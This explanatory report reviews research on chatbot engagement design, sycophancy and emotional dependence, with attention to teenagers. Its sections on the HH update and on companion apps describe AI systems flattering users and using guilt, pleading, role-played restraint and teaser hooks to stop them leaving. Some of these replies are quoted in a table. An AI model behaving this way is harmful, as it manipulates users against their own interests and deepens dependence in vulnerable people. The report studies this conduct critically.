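*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, gives a fuller account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had prepared many versions of the update, and one they called HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users too much. OpenAI doesn't mention the daily return in its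 own account, but it lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure.

Withdrawing HH did not solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which was among "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

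The episode is good evidence that training on approval can make a chatbot more agreeable, but weaker evidence that it makes conversations longer, because neither account includes figures on how long people talked to HH. Chai tested the link between approval and conversation length more directly. It trained a reward model on users' star ratings and used it to select replies. Conversations became about 9 or 10 per cent longer when it selected replies likely to get at least two or three stars out of four. Selecting for four stars made no reliable difference (1.2 per cent, with a margin of 2.5 points). Selecting for approval therefore lengthened conversations on that app, but apparently by much less than selecting replies that users were likely to answer.

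### The *Science* study of sycophantic advice

A larger study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), examined whether flattery makes people want to come back. It first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often. The comparison included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a dispute. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models on average took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

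The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. The most realistic was a live chat, in which 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them, chosen at random, used a chatbot instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified, while the other half used one instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards everyone answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

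Compared with people who met the critical chatbot, those who met the agreeable one:

- felt 25 per cent more in the right
- were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship
- rated the replies 9 per cent higher in quality
- were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions

In the other two experiments, adults imagined themselves in a dispute, read one reply and wrote to the other person involved. Among those who had read a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an agreeable one. The researchers also varied the tone, but a warm, chatty style made no reliable difference to people's judgements or to whether they would come back. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, younger adolescents preferred a relational chatbot.

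Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to curb sycophancy, because the feature that does the harm also drives engagement. Their experiments support the claim about harm better than the claim about engagement. Every live conversation lasted eight rounds, so the study could not show whether agreement makes people talk longer. Participants said they would return, but the researchers did not check whether they did. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the 13 per cent gap between a chatbot that takes your side and one that tells you that you behaved badly may reflect dislike of criticism as much as enjoyment of praise. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement.

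The participants were also well past adolescence, with a mean age of 35.6 in the live chat, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Adolescents' sensitivity to social feedback could make praise more attractive to them and criticism more painful, but nobody has repeated the experiment with 15-year-olds.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A company can add a feature that holds users' attention without changing how it trains its model, and a good place to look for one is in how the app responds when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had GPT-4o write the user's side of a short chat, sent those messages to the real apps, and after four exchanges sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people read all the replies to these goodbyes, 200 from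 each app.

In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies tried to keep the user by emotional means:

| App | Replies that tried to keep the user |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The character sometimes suggested the user was leaving too soon, sometimes pleaded, and sometimes hinted at a secret or a photograph the user would miss. In about one in eight of these cases, it spoke as if it could physically stop the user from going.

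Most people never see such a reply, because they close the app without saying goodbye. In the three sets of real conversations studied, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent contained a goodbye. If 37.4 per cent of those goodbyes drew such a reply, it would appear in roughly 4 to 9 per cent of conversations, though this estimate mixes data from different products. Goodbyes were more common in long conversations, appearing in over 50 per cent of them, so the heaviest users would see these replies most often.

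To test whether the replies keep people chatting, the researchers built their own chatbot and had 1,161 American adults (mean age 42) talk to it for 15 minutes. Everyone then sent a goodbye, got one of six replies at random, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
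| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?", with a remark about just getting to know each other | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

De Freitas and colleagues summarise this as up to 14 times more engagement. That figure is accurate for messages but sounds more dramatic than it is, because hardly anyone wrote anything after a friendly farewell. The most effective reply kept people for an extra minute and 22 seconds.

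People who got the teaser stayed because they were curious, while some of those who got the other replies were annoyed and wrote back to complain. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra messages in any group. Among 250 people who wrote again, 75 per cent repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite about it. A girl who has learned that it is rude to walk off while somebody is talking may find it harder to leave than a 42-year-old paid to take part, but that is a guess, and De Freitas and colleagues call for research on adolescents.

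The clingy replies may be bad for business. In another test, 1,137 other adults each read one of the exchanges and rated their intention to stop using such an app. The score was 70 out of 100 after the plea and 74 after the grabbed arm, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. The teaser, which prolonged conversations most, scored 43 and did not seem to put people off. A company that tracked only usage and complaints would have good reason to keep the teaser.

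It is not known whether any company wrote these replies on purpose. They could come from training, from a developer's instructions or from the way a model imitates fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a jealous vampire who won't let the user go may simply be in character. The paper's argument for design rests partly on Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, where none of the replies discouraged users from leaving. Flourish shows that an app can let people leave, but it differs from the other apps in having no cast of romantic characters as well as in its business model. Chai, which had once selected replies for conversation length, had the fewest replies of this kind among the five commercial apps, which suggests that optimising for longer conversations doesn't automatically produce replies that discourage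 leaving.

### Subscriptions, advertising and notifications

How a company earns money affects what kind of use it wants. An app that shows advertisements can sell more of them if people stay longer. An app with a flat monthly fee earns nothing from an extra hour and has to pay for the computing, so it mainly needs people to renew. De Freitas and colleagues found advertisements in PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, and paid extras in all the apps except Flourish.

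A third arrangement is to limit free messages and charge users to keep talking. In 2022, Chai allowed people who hadn't paid at most 70 messages a day. The graph of conversation lengths in Chai's records has a spike at exactly 70, made by users who used their whole allowance on one conversation. Asking for money is effective when the limit interrupts a comforting conversation or a cliffhanger.

OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and was preparing to sell advertising by late 2025. That December, Altman told staff in a "code red" memo that the company would delay advertising and other projects to improve the chatbot, according to Fortune (2025), which cites other newspapers. An Associated Press story in Newsday lists the priorities as speed, reliability and personalisation. The delay suggests that OpenAI then cared more about keeping its users than about earning more from each of them. Bloomberg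 Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling with subscriber cancellations.

Notifications would be the most direct way to bring people back. If Hanna got a message at four in the afternoon saying that a character had been thinking about her, it could start a conversation she had not planned. De Freitas and colleagues studied only replies inside the chat, so their results can't be extended to notifications.

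### The companies' case

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The company adds that it hopes satisfied users will subscribe.

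Warmth and memory can also be defended as useful to the person using the chatbot. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks for help before a difficult talk with their boss and gets practice scenarios or a pep talk tailored to them. A chatbot that knew nothing about the person and showed no interest in how they felt would do this badly. De Freitas and colleagues, who are not defenders of the industry, cite their own earlier work, in which AI companions eased loneliness because people felt heard. On this view, the features that critics call hooks make the support good, and people come back because it helps them.

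Some users want the warmth. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and handled signs of distress better. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. By October Altman was promising a friendlier ChatGPT again, and customers could choose its personality.

### What inside evidence adds

Hill and Valentino-DeVries' reporting supports part of OpenAI's account, because the measure it repeatedly describes is how many people return, not how long they stay. In early 2023 OpenAI contracted an audience measurement company to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that this was controversial at the time. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. In October that year Turley declared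 a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

People don't necessarily return to a product because it is useful. HH had the better figures for daily return, yet within three days OpenAI judged it unfit to use. People may come back because a chatbot helps them or because it tells them they are brilliant, and the count of returning users is the same in both cases. For emotional dependence, a target for daily return is arguably more worrying than one for session length. Leila, who sends ten messages every night because she can't settle without them, adds little to the average session length but counts as a returning user every day.

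This evidence has limits. Many of the employees spoke anonymously, reporters described the memos instead of publishing them, and none of the figures are broken down by age. A company could also meet a target of 5 per cent more daily users by attracting new people with better answers to chemistry questions.

Lawsuits have so far produced more accusations than documents. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a complaint that Character.AI's characters entice children in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". The Florida Attorney General alleges that minors have become addicted to ChatGPT and that it "feigns human compassion to collect their data". These are one side's claims, which can appear in a complaint before they are tested in court.

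Internal documents like those disclosed about social media companies are missing for chatbot companies. Bloomberg Law's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) describes internal papers, shown in open court, on links between the platforms and users' mental health, and earlier ones on strategies to keep people returning. Miller's *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits that parents had brought over suicides and other harm to teenagers. The settlement removes one occasion on which similar papers might have become public, though it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

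### Telling design from demand

Design and demand are hard to separate because companies use demand to choose designs. OpenAI could end up with a flattering chatbot without anyone setting out to build one. Engineers made many versions, and the company released the one users came back to most. It is therefore more useful to ask what executives measured, and what they did when the measurements conflicted with other evidence, than whether they meant to hook anyone. The records that would settle this are the reward signals and their weights, the results of each A/B test, and the decisions on versions that brought users back more often but worried testers. The public has a detailed account of one such decision, about a version called HH.

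Outsiders could partly test why companion apps plead with users who say goodbye. They could send the same farewells to an app and to its underlying model without the app's instructions, and try both company-written and user-written characters within the app. If the pleading appeared only with the app's instructions, a developer put it there. Genre would be a better explanation for pleading that came only from characters such as jealous vampires.

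The best evidence about a chatbot's features would come from turning them off for randomly chosen users. Suppose an app stopped ending its replies with questions for a random half of its users, and their average session fell from 40 minutes to 25. If those users said a week later that they had got the help they wanted, the design rather than their need for help accounted for the other 15 minutes. If they missed the questions and chose to turn them back on, they had wanted at least some of that time.

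Even then, the timing of the choice matters. Hanna might turn the questions back on at midnight, when she is upset and halfway through a conversation, even if at noon she would have preferred a chatbot that wrapped things up by ten. Similarly, some of the demand for a warm chatbot among people who mourned GPT-4o may have come from months of using one. To test this fairly, companies would ask people in advance how long they want to talk, compare the answers with how long they actually talk to each version, and report the results separately for 13-year-olds and 30-year-olds. Companies already run the A/B tests, so they would mainly need to add the question and the breakdown by age.

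## Does heavier personal use make people lonelier or more dependent?

Adults who spend more time talking to chatbots tend to be lonelier and more dependent on them, but no experiment has shown that the extra time causes this. Experiments have shown that personal conversations can make adults rely more on a chatbot and want more such conversations. Researchers found little or no change in wellbeing after a month of these conversations, though people often feel less lonely right after one. None of these experiments included school pupils.

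### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. Researchers instructed 981 adults, whose average age was 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The participants and ChatGPT exchanged more than 300,000 messages.

The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode and a type of conversation, which made nine groups of about 110 people each. The three modes were text, a voice with a professional manner, and a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Some people could talk about anything. Others got a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. The rest got a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology.

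Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

- loneliness
- time and contact with family, friends and other people
- emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it
- problematic use

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than people who could choose their own topics (a coefficient of 0.03), but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06) and with less problematic use (−0.03). These differences faded among people who chatted for longer each day. Among these heavier users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence than conversations on topics people chose themselves.

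Most people would expect the opposite, since a chat about the history of technology seems unlikely to start an emotional bond. The scale may have measured functional dependence as well as emotional dependence, which would explain the result.

However, the finding may not need an explanation. A later abstract of the same trial, for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. It also no longer reports the advantages of voice over text that were in the March version.

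A weakness in the March analysis could account for part of the change. It compared the groups at equal daily minutes, but the group people were assigned to affected how long they used the chatbot. People who typed averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and people with the engaging voice averaged 6.2, so six minutes a day was ordinary for a voice user but marked a fairly keen text user. If keen users tend to be people who are having a bad month, text will look worse than voice at equal minutes even if neither has any effect.

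The later result is safer to rely on, but it doesn't prove that personal talk is harmless, because participants used the chatbot so little. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, less than the hour Hanna spent in a single evening on the quarrel with her friend.

### The minutes were not random

In both versions, people who used the chatbot more ended up worse off. In the March analysis, longer daily use was associated with more loneliness, less contact with other people, more problematic use and, most strongly, more emotional dependence. The trial does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because the researchers randomised the mode and the topic but let participants choose how long to talk.

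A life event can make someone both talk to a chatbot longer and feel lonelier, even if the chatbot doesn't add to the loneliness. Suppose two women get the same personal prompts. One has an uneventful month and talks for five minutes a day. The other's marriage breaks up in the second week, so she starts talking for twenty minutes a day and ends the month lonelier than she began it. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for a breakup during the study. To test the effect of time, they would have had to assign some people to talk for five minutes and others for thirty.

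The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks and so did contact with other people. The researchers point out that holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

### Personal talk changes whom people turn to

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes data from the same 981 people, using survey answers the earlier analyses had left out. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would choose AI for talking about personal issues and whether they would choose a person. They could say yes to both.

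| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI: start | End | Would choose a person: start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

A month of impersonal conversations with AI changed almost nothing. After a month of personal conversations, more people would take a personal matter to AI and fewer would take it to a person. People who could choose their topics also became more likely to turn to AI, but their shift away from people was too small to be statistically reliable.

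The comparison is weaker because the groups differed at the start. In the personal group, 31.6 per cent would already have chosen AI, against 20.2 per cent in the impersonal group. With about 330 people in each, chance would seldom produce a gap that large. It may have arisen because the researchers dropped more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly for missing daily tasks or surveys. If people who disliked talking to a machine about their lives gave up on the personal prompts sooner, those who remained would already have been keener on AI. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting preference and still found the effect, but they couldn't adjust for everything that made people stay.

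Two shorter experiments in the same paper support the result. In each, people with an average age of about 40 recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. The shift towards AI also appeared among people who had preferred a stranger but were assigned the AI.

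This is some of the best evidence that a personal conversation, even one lasting five minutes, makes the next one more likely. But it isn't evidence of dependence. At the end of the month of personal conversations, 72.3 per cent of participants would still take a personal issue to a person, and nobody checked whom they turned to the next time something went wrong.

### What raises attachment

The most informative trials on attachment come from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The sample matched the adult population in the census. In a second trial, 1,506 other adults each had a single conversation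 and answered questions again a month later.

The researchers varied how much the model behaved like someone seeking a relationship. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with joking, claiming feelings and showing personal interest in the user. Adding this pattern (a "steering vector") makes the replies friendlier, and subtracting it makes them colder. They scaled the pattern by a multiplier from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), with 0 leaving the model unaltered. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British political debates, and to use a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

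Participants rated most things from 0 to 100. The table gives the difference, in points, that each assignment made.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking rather than distant model | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with disclosing private matters | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

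Relationship-seeking models also made people 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, a possible sign of emotional dependence. The sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily access.

Part of the gap in reliance between emotional and political topics comes from the topics themselves. The reliance questions covered whether people wanted to discuss problems with the model between sessions and whether they acted on its advice, and someone who spends a month debating pensions policy gets little advice to act on. But the gap also widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, which the choice of topics alone wouldn't explain.

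Attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking multiplier of about 0.5, and people liked the most relationship-seeking version less. Kirk and colleagues then scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale and found that the median 2025 model scored 0.28. Ordinary chatbots were therefore already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment, and were getting closer each year. Memory made little difference to attachment, although people often name it as a reason for feeling close to a chatbot.

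How much people liked the models and how much they wanted them also diverged. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, that lead had shrunk to 4 points, while sadness at parting had grown. About 23 per cent of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. This pattern was more common among people given both a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics, with one extra case for every 11 people compared with those given a distant model and politics.

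Kirk and colleagues call this a signal of dependency forming. "Dependency" is a strong word for a change in the direction of two ratings. The change doesn't show that anybody neglected a friend or lost sleep, and a participant can feel a little sad when a month's routine ends without depending on it.

Neither relationship-seeking nor distant models improved users' wellbeing over a month. The two had the same effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and on social health (loneliness and social connection). Mood rose slightly more after a conversation with a relationship-seeking model, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the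 48th percentile.

Emotional conversations may not have caused even that small harm. People who talked about their feelings for a month were no better or worse off than people who had only one conversation, while those who talked about politics were slightly better off. The researchers did not assign people at random between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the others. They suggest that emotional talk may simply have taken the place of something more useful.

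### A chatbot or a diary

Kirk and colleagues compared two kinds of conversation, while Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, compared conversation with writing a journal. Their experiment was small, but its participants were closer in age to young users. They recruited 86 people at a university in Singapore, 52 of whom remained in the final sample. For five evenings, each person talked to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes. For another five, they wrote about whatever they liked in a document. The researchers randomized the order and left two days between the two periods.

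Dependence on AI averaged 2.66 out of 5 after the week of friendly chat and 2.61 after the week of journaling, a difference well within what chance could produce. Loneliness did not differ reliably either. People did find AI more empathic after chatting, by 16 points out of 100.

Self-esteem was a little higher after journaling than after chatting (2.72 against 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 4). Ho and colleagues suggest that writing prompts more reflection than talking to a supportive chatbot. They took no measurements before the experiment, so journaling may have raised self-esteem, chatting may have lowered it, or both. The difference may also be due to chance, because self-esteem was one of ten wellbeing measures. If ten independent tests each have a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

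Five evenings are also too short a time to learn much about dependence. Leila took much longer than that to start needing her ten messages a night, and a two-day break would have done little to change that.

### Two weeks without AI

Taking chatbots away, rather than handing them out, lets an experiment study people who have used them for years. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. They asked about half, chosen at random, to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices.

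People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who did not, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and broader wellbeing did not change reliably.

The participants rarely confided in ChatGPT, so doing so is unlikely to have been what made them lonely. Some 84 per cent used it mostly for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. When they stopped using it, they mainly lost help with tasks. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead, and a few minutes of that may lead to a longer talk. If Hanna had no chatbot to plan her *Macbeth* essay, she might have to ask a girl from her English class, and the contact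 could do her more good that week than the essay.

In the trial, people who spent more time on AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up. If long daily use made people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most. People who had held an account the longest did benefit more. However, participants estimated both their daily use and the age of their accounts, and errors in the daily estimates could hide a real link.

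The effect on loneliness is small, and the evidence for it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus for it. Some may have noticed or reported more company because they expected it. Zhao and colleagues asked the comparison group to give up AI for one day to make the two experiences more alike, but more people dropped out of that group (26 per cent) than the two-week group (14 per cent). The researchers got similar results when they corrected for this difference. In the two-week group, 42 per cent of comments about social life described little or no change.

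*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to use either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their in-person contact and were more likely to return to the chatbot. This may be because friends who sometimes disagree seem harder to deal with by comparison.

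### Relief from loneliness

There is good evidence of a short-term benefit. In the last experiment of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and colleagues, about 700 people either talked to an AI companion or took part in a control condition, and then rated their loneliness. The average rating was 25.6 in the companion group and 36.9 in the control group. This difference, 0.40 standard deviations, is four times as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found. The researchers asked about loneliness only after the conversation, so that an earlier question couldn't prompt people to report an improvement.

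*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews evidence that companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-based assistant did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief also appeared in a week-long study. It seems to come from feeling heard.

In another study in the same review, people who texted daily with a randomly assigned peer became less lonely than those who texted with an AI companion. The peers had met briefly in person beforehand, which gave them an advantage, but someone could arrange such a meeting for a lonely student too.

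The benefit also depends on what people want. In Shi and colleagues' short experiments, people who chose the AI and got it rated their conversations as more empathic and satisfying than people who talked to a stranger rated theirs. Those who had wanted a human mostly rated the AI no better than a stranger. The AI's replies to both groups scored equally on empathy when rated by a language model, so the difference probably came from how people interpreted them. A teenager who prefers a chatbot because it won't judge her may get more comfort from it than the average adult in an experiment, and may also have less reason to look for comfort elsewhere.

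Most of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) were positive about their romantic relationships with AI. One had been crying on the floor, certain that no human could help, and felt at peace after messaging her companion. Another said that her AI companion's presence helped her keep taking her medication. A participant who wasn't sure whether the AI had given the right answer or just the one they wanted to hear felt helped either way. These are people's own accounts of their relationships, and someone whose AI romance had gone badly might be less willing to talk about it. The accounts can't show what would have happened without the AI, but help with taking medication is a benefit that a loneliness score wouldn't measure.

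The short and long experiments are compatible, since a conversation can make someone feel less lonely that evening without changing how many friends they have a month later. Likewise, in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's mood improved after conversations but their social health did not change. Temporary relief can still be worth having, but it becomes a problem if it delays something with a lasting benefit, such as making up with a friend.

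### A year of use

Few experiments run for more than a month, so to study longer periods researchers have to follow people who choose for themselves how much they use chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults from four Western countries for 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Their results depend on how they measured loneliness.

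When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but not the reverse. Only the first result suggests that chatbots make people lonelier.

Either measure could be misleading. A single question is sensitive to a bad week and easily skewed by chance. A broad measure is steadier, so it may be slow to show a real change. Folk and Dunn think loneliness may both lead people to use chatbots and increase as they use them, but they urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

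*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it heavily at first tended to keep doing so, and they later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves.

How people used Character.AI at the start of the study did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later, but there was an indirect link. People who used it more at the start also used it more at the end, those who used it more at the end spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

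It's plausible that chatbots displace company, and Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests the same. But the last two links in this chain rest on answers that people gave in the same survey, at the end of the year. Someone who had lost touch with friends that spring might have turned to Character.AI because they were seeing fewer people, and the statistics would look the same. The link is also very weak. A person one standard deviation above average in intensity of use scored 0.17 standard deviations lower on time with others, and each standard deviation less time with others was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a difference in wellbeing of 0.02 standard deviations.

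The study provides even less evidence about people who stopped using Character.AI. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped. Another 743 never answered it. The results could understate the harm if some of them were too absorbed or too unhappy to reply, or overstate it if some had found better things to do.

### Character.AI users and their chats

The same group at Stanford and other universities had earlier surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, for a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also collected 4,664 chat sessions, containing 464,687 messages, from 237 of these adults.

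People's stated reasons for using Character.AI describe their actual use poorly. Only 11.8 per cent gave companionship as their main reason, but 51 per cent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Emotional or social support came up in 80.3 per cent of the donated chat sessions, and romantic or intimate role-play in 68 per cent. Asking only for the main reason would miss most of this. The session figures may overstate how many people seek companionship, because someone writing a love story with a character will produce affectionate messages without seeking company.

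People who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall, but those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, by roughly half a standard deviation. The gap was larger among those who used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use it for companionship.

This is the clearest sign that the purpose of use matters more than the amount. It is weak evidence of harm, though, because the researchers surveyed each person only once. The wellbeing scale also includes questions on loneliness, social support and belonging, so people who go to a chatbot because they lack company will by definition score low on these, whatever the chatbot does for them afterwards.

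Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* says that users with few offline contacts felt lonelier "after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The study can't show this, because the researchers didn't measure users' loneliness before and after. The researchers describe their results more carefully, and they found no evidence that companionship use changed the link between a small social network and low wellbeing.

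### What this means for minors

None of these experiments included 15-year-olds. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial were 40 on average, and Kirk and colleagues' sample matched the adult population. The Singapore experiment came closest to testing young users, with 52 people over ten evenings.

Some of the adult results probably apply to teenagers too. Adolescents can feel relief at being heard, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment they preferred the chatbot that claimed to care. Personal conversations made adults more inclined to return to AI, and there is no obvious reason why teenagers would respond differently. It is harder to say whether teenagers would become more attached than adults. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, older participants were slightly more likely to become emotionally dependent, but that trend among adults may not hold for 15-year-olds.

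Chatbot use could isolate teenagers less than adults, or more. An adult who works from home may speak to nobody on a day when ChatGPT answers all her questions, whereas Hanna will sit in a classroom with 25 other people however she uses her phone. But asking for help is one way teenagers make friends, and at her age Hanna needs practice at making up after a quarrel. An adult who relies on a chatbot for this for two weeks can still draw on decades of experience.

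Few studies follow minors over time. The study of 3,843 Chinese adolescents linked distress to later AI dependence, but did not link dependence to later distress. Its questions were about compulsive use, so it provides little evidence about teenagers who rely on a chatbot for comfort. It also measured anxiety and depression rather than loneliness.

Maheux and her colleagues at the University of North Carolina have studied middle-school pupils in one American state but had not published their results by the end of October 2026. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Maheux says preliminary data suggest that young people with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse. If so, some of the distressed Ontario pupils who confided in chatbots may have turned to AI because they were unhappy, some may have become unhappier through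 using it, and both may be true of others.

Researchers could find out more without giving a chatbot to any child who doesn't already use one. With parents' consent, they could ask a random half of a group of teenage users to stop for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with adults, and count how many people each teenager in the group talked to. They would have to take care with those who depend on the chatbot most, because a teenager who confides only in it might confide in no one during those two weeks.

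## What happens when a long conversation involves a young person in crisis?

A chatbot that gives a suicidal teenager a crisis line number early in a conversation may give a dangerous answer hours later. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in ChatGPT in August 2025, and ChatGPT's scores on the company's own tests have risen since. But OpenAI has not published separate scores for teenagers. No court has decided whether a chatbot caused either of the two best-known deaths, those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

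### Why a trial of a thousand people can miss severe harm

Most month-long trials of chatbots compare averages, which can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose 500 people use a chatbot for a month, and on a 100-point wellbeing scale, 499 gain one point and one loses 60. The average rises by 0.88 points, so researchers who looked only at the average would call the chatbot mildly helpful.

In most trials that person wouldn't be in the sample at all. Suppose, purely for illustration, that personal conversations with a chatbot push one user in 10,000 into a life-threatening crisis. The chance that a trial of 1,000 people includes no such case is

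(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

so nine trials in ten would find nothing. Researchers would need about 30,000 people for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a single case. They would need many more to show that the chatbot was responsible, because some people reach such a crisis without one. A trial of 1,000 people with no cases can only rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000.

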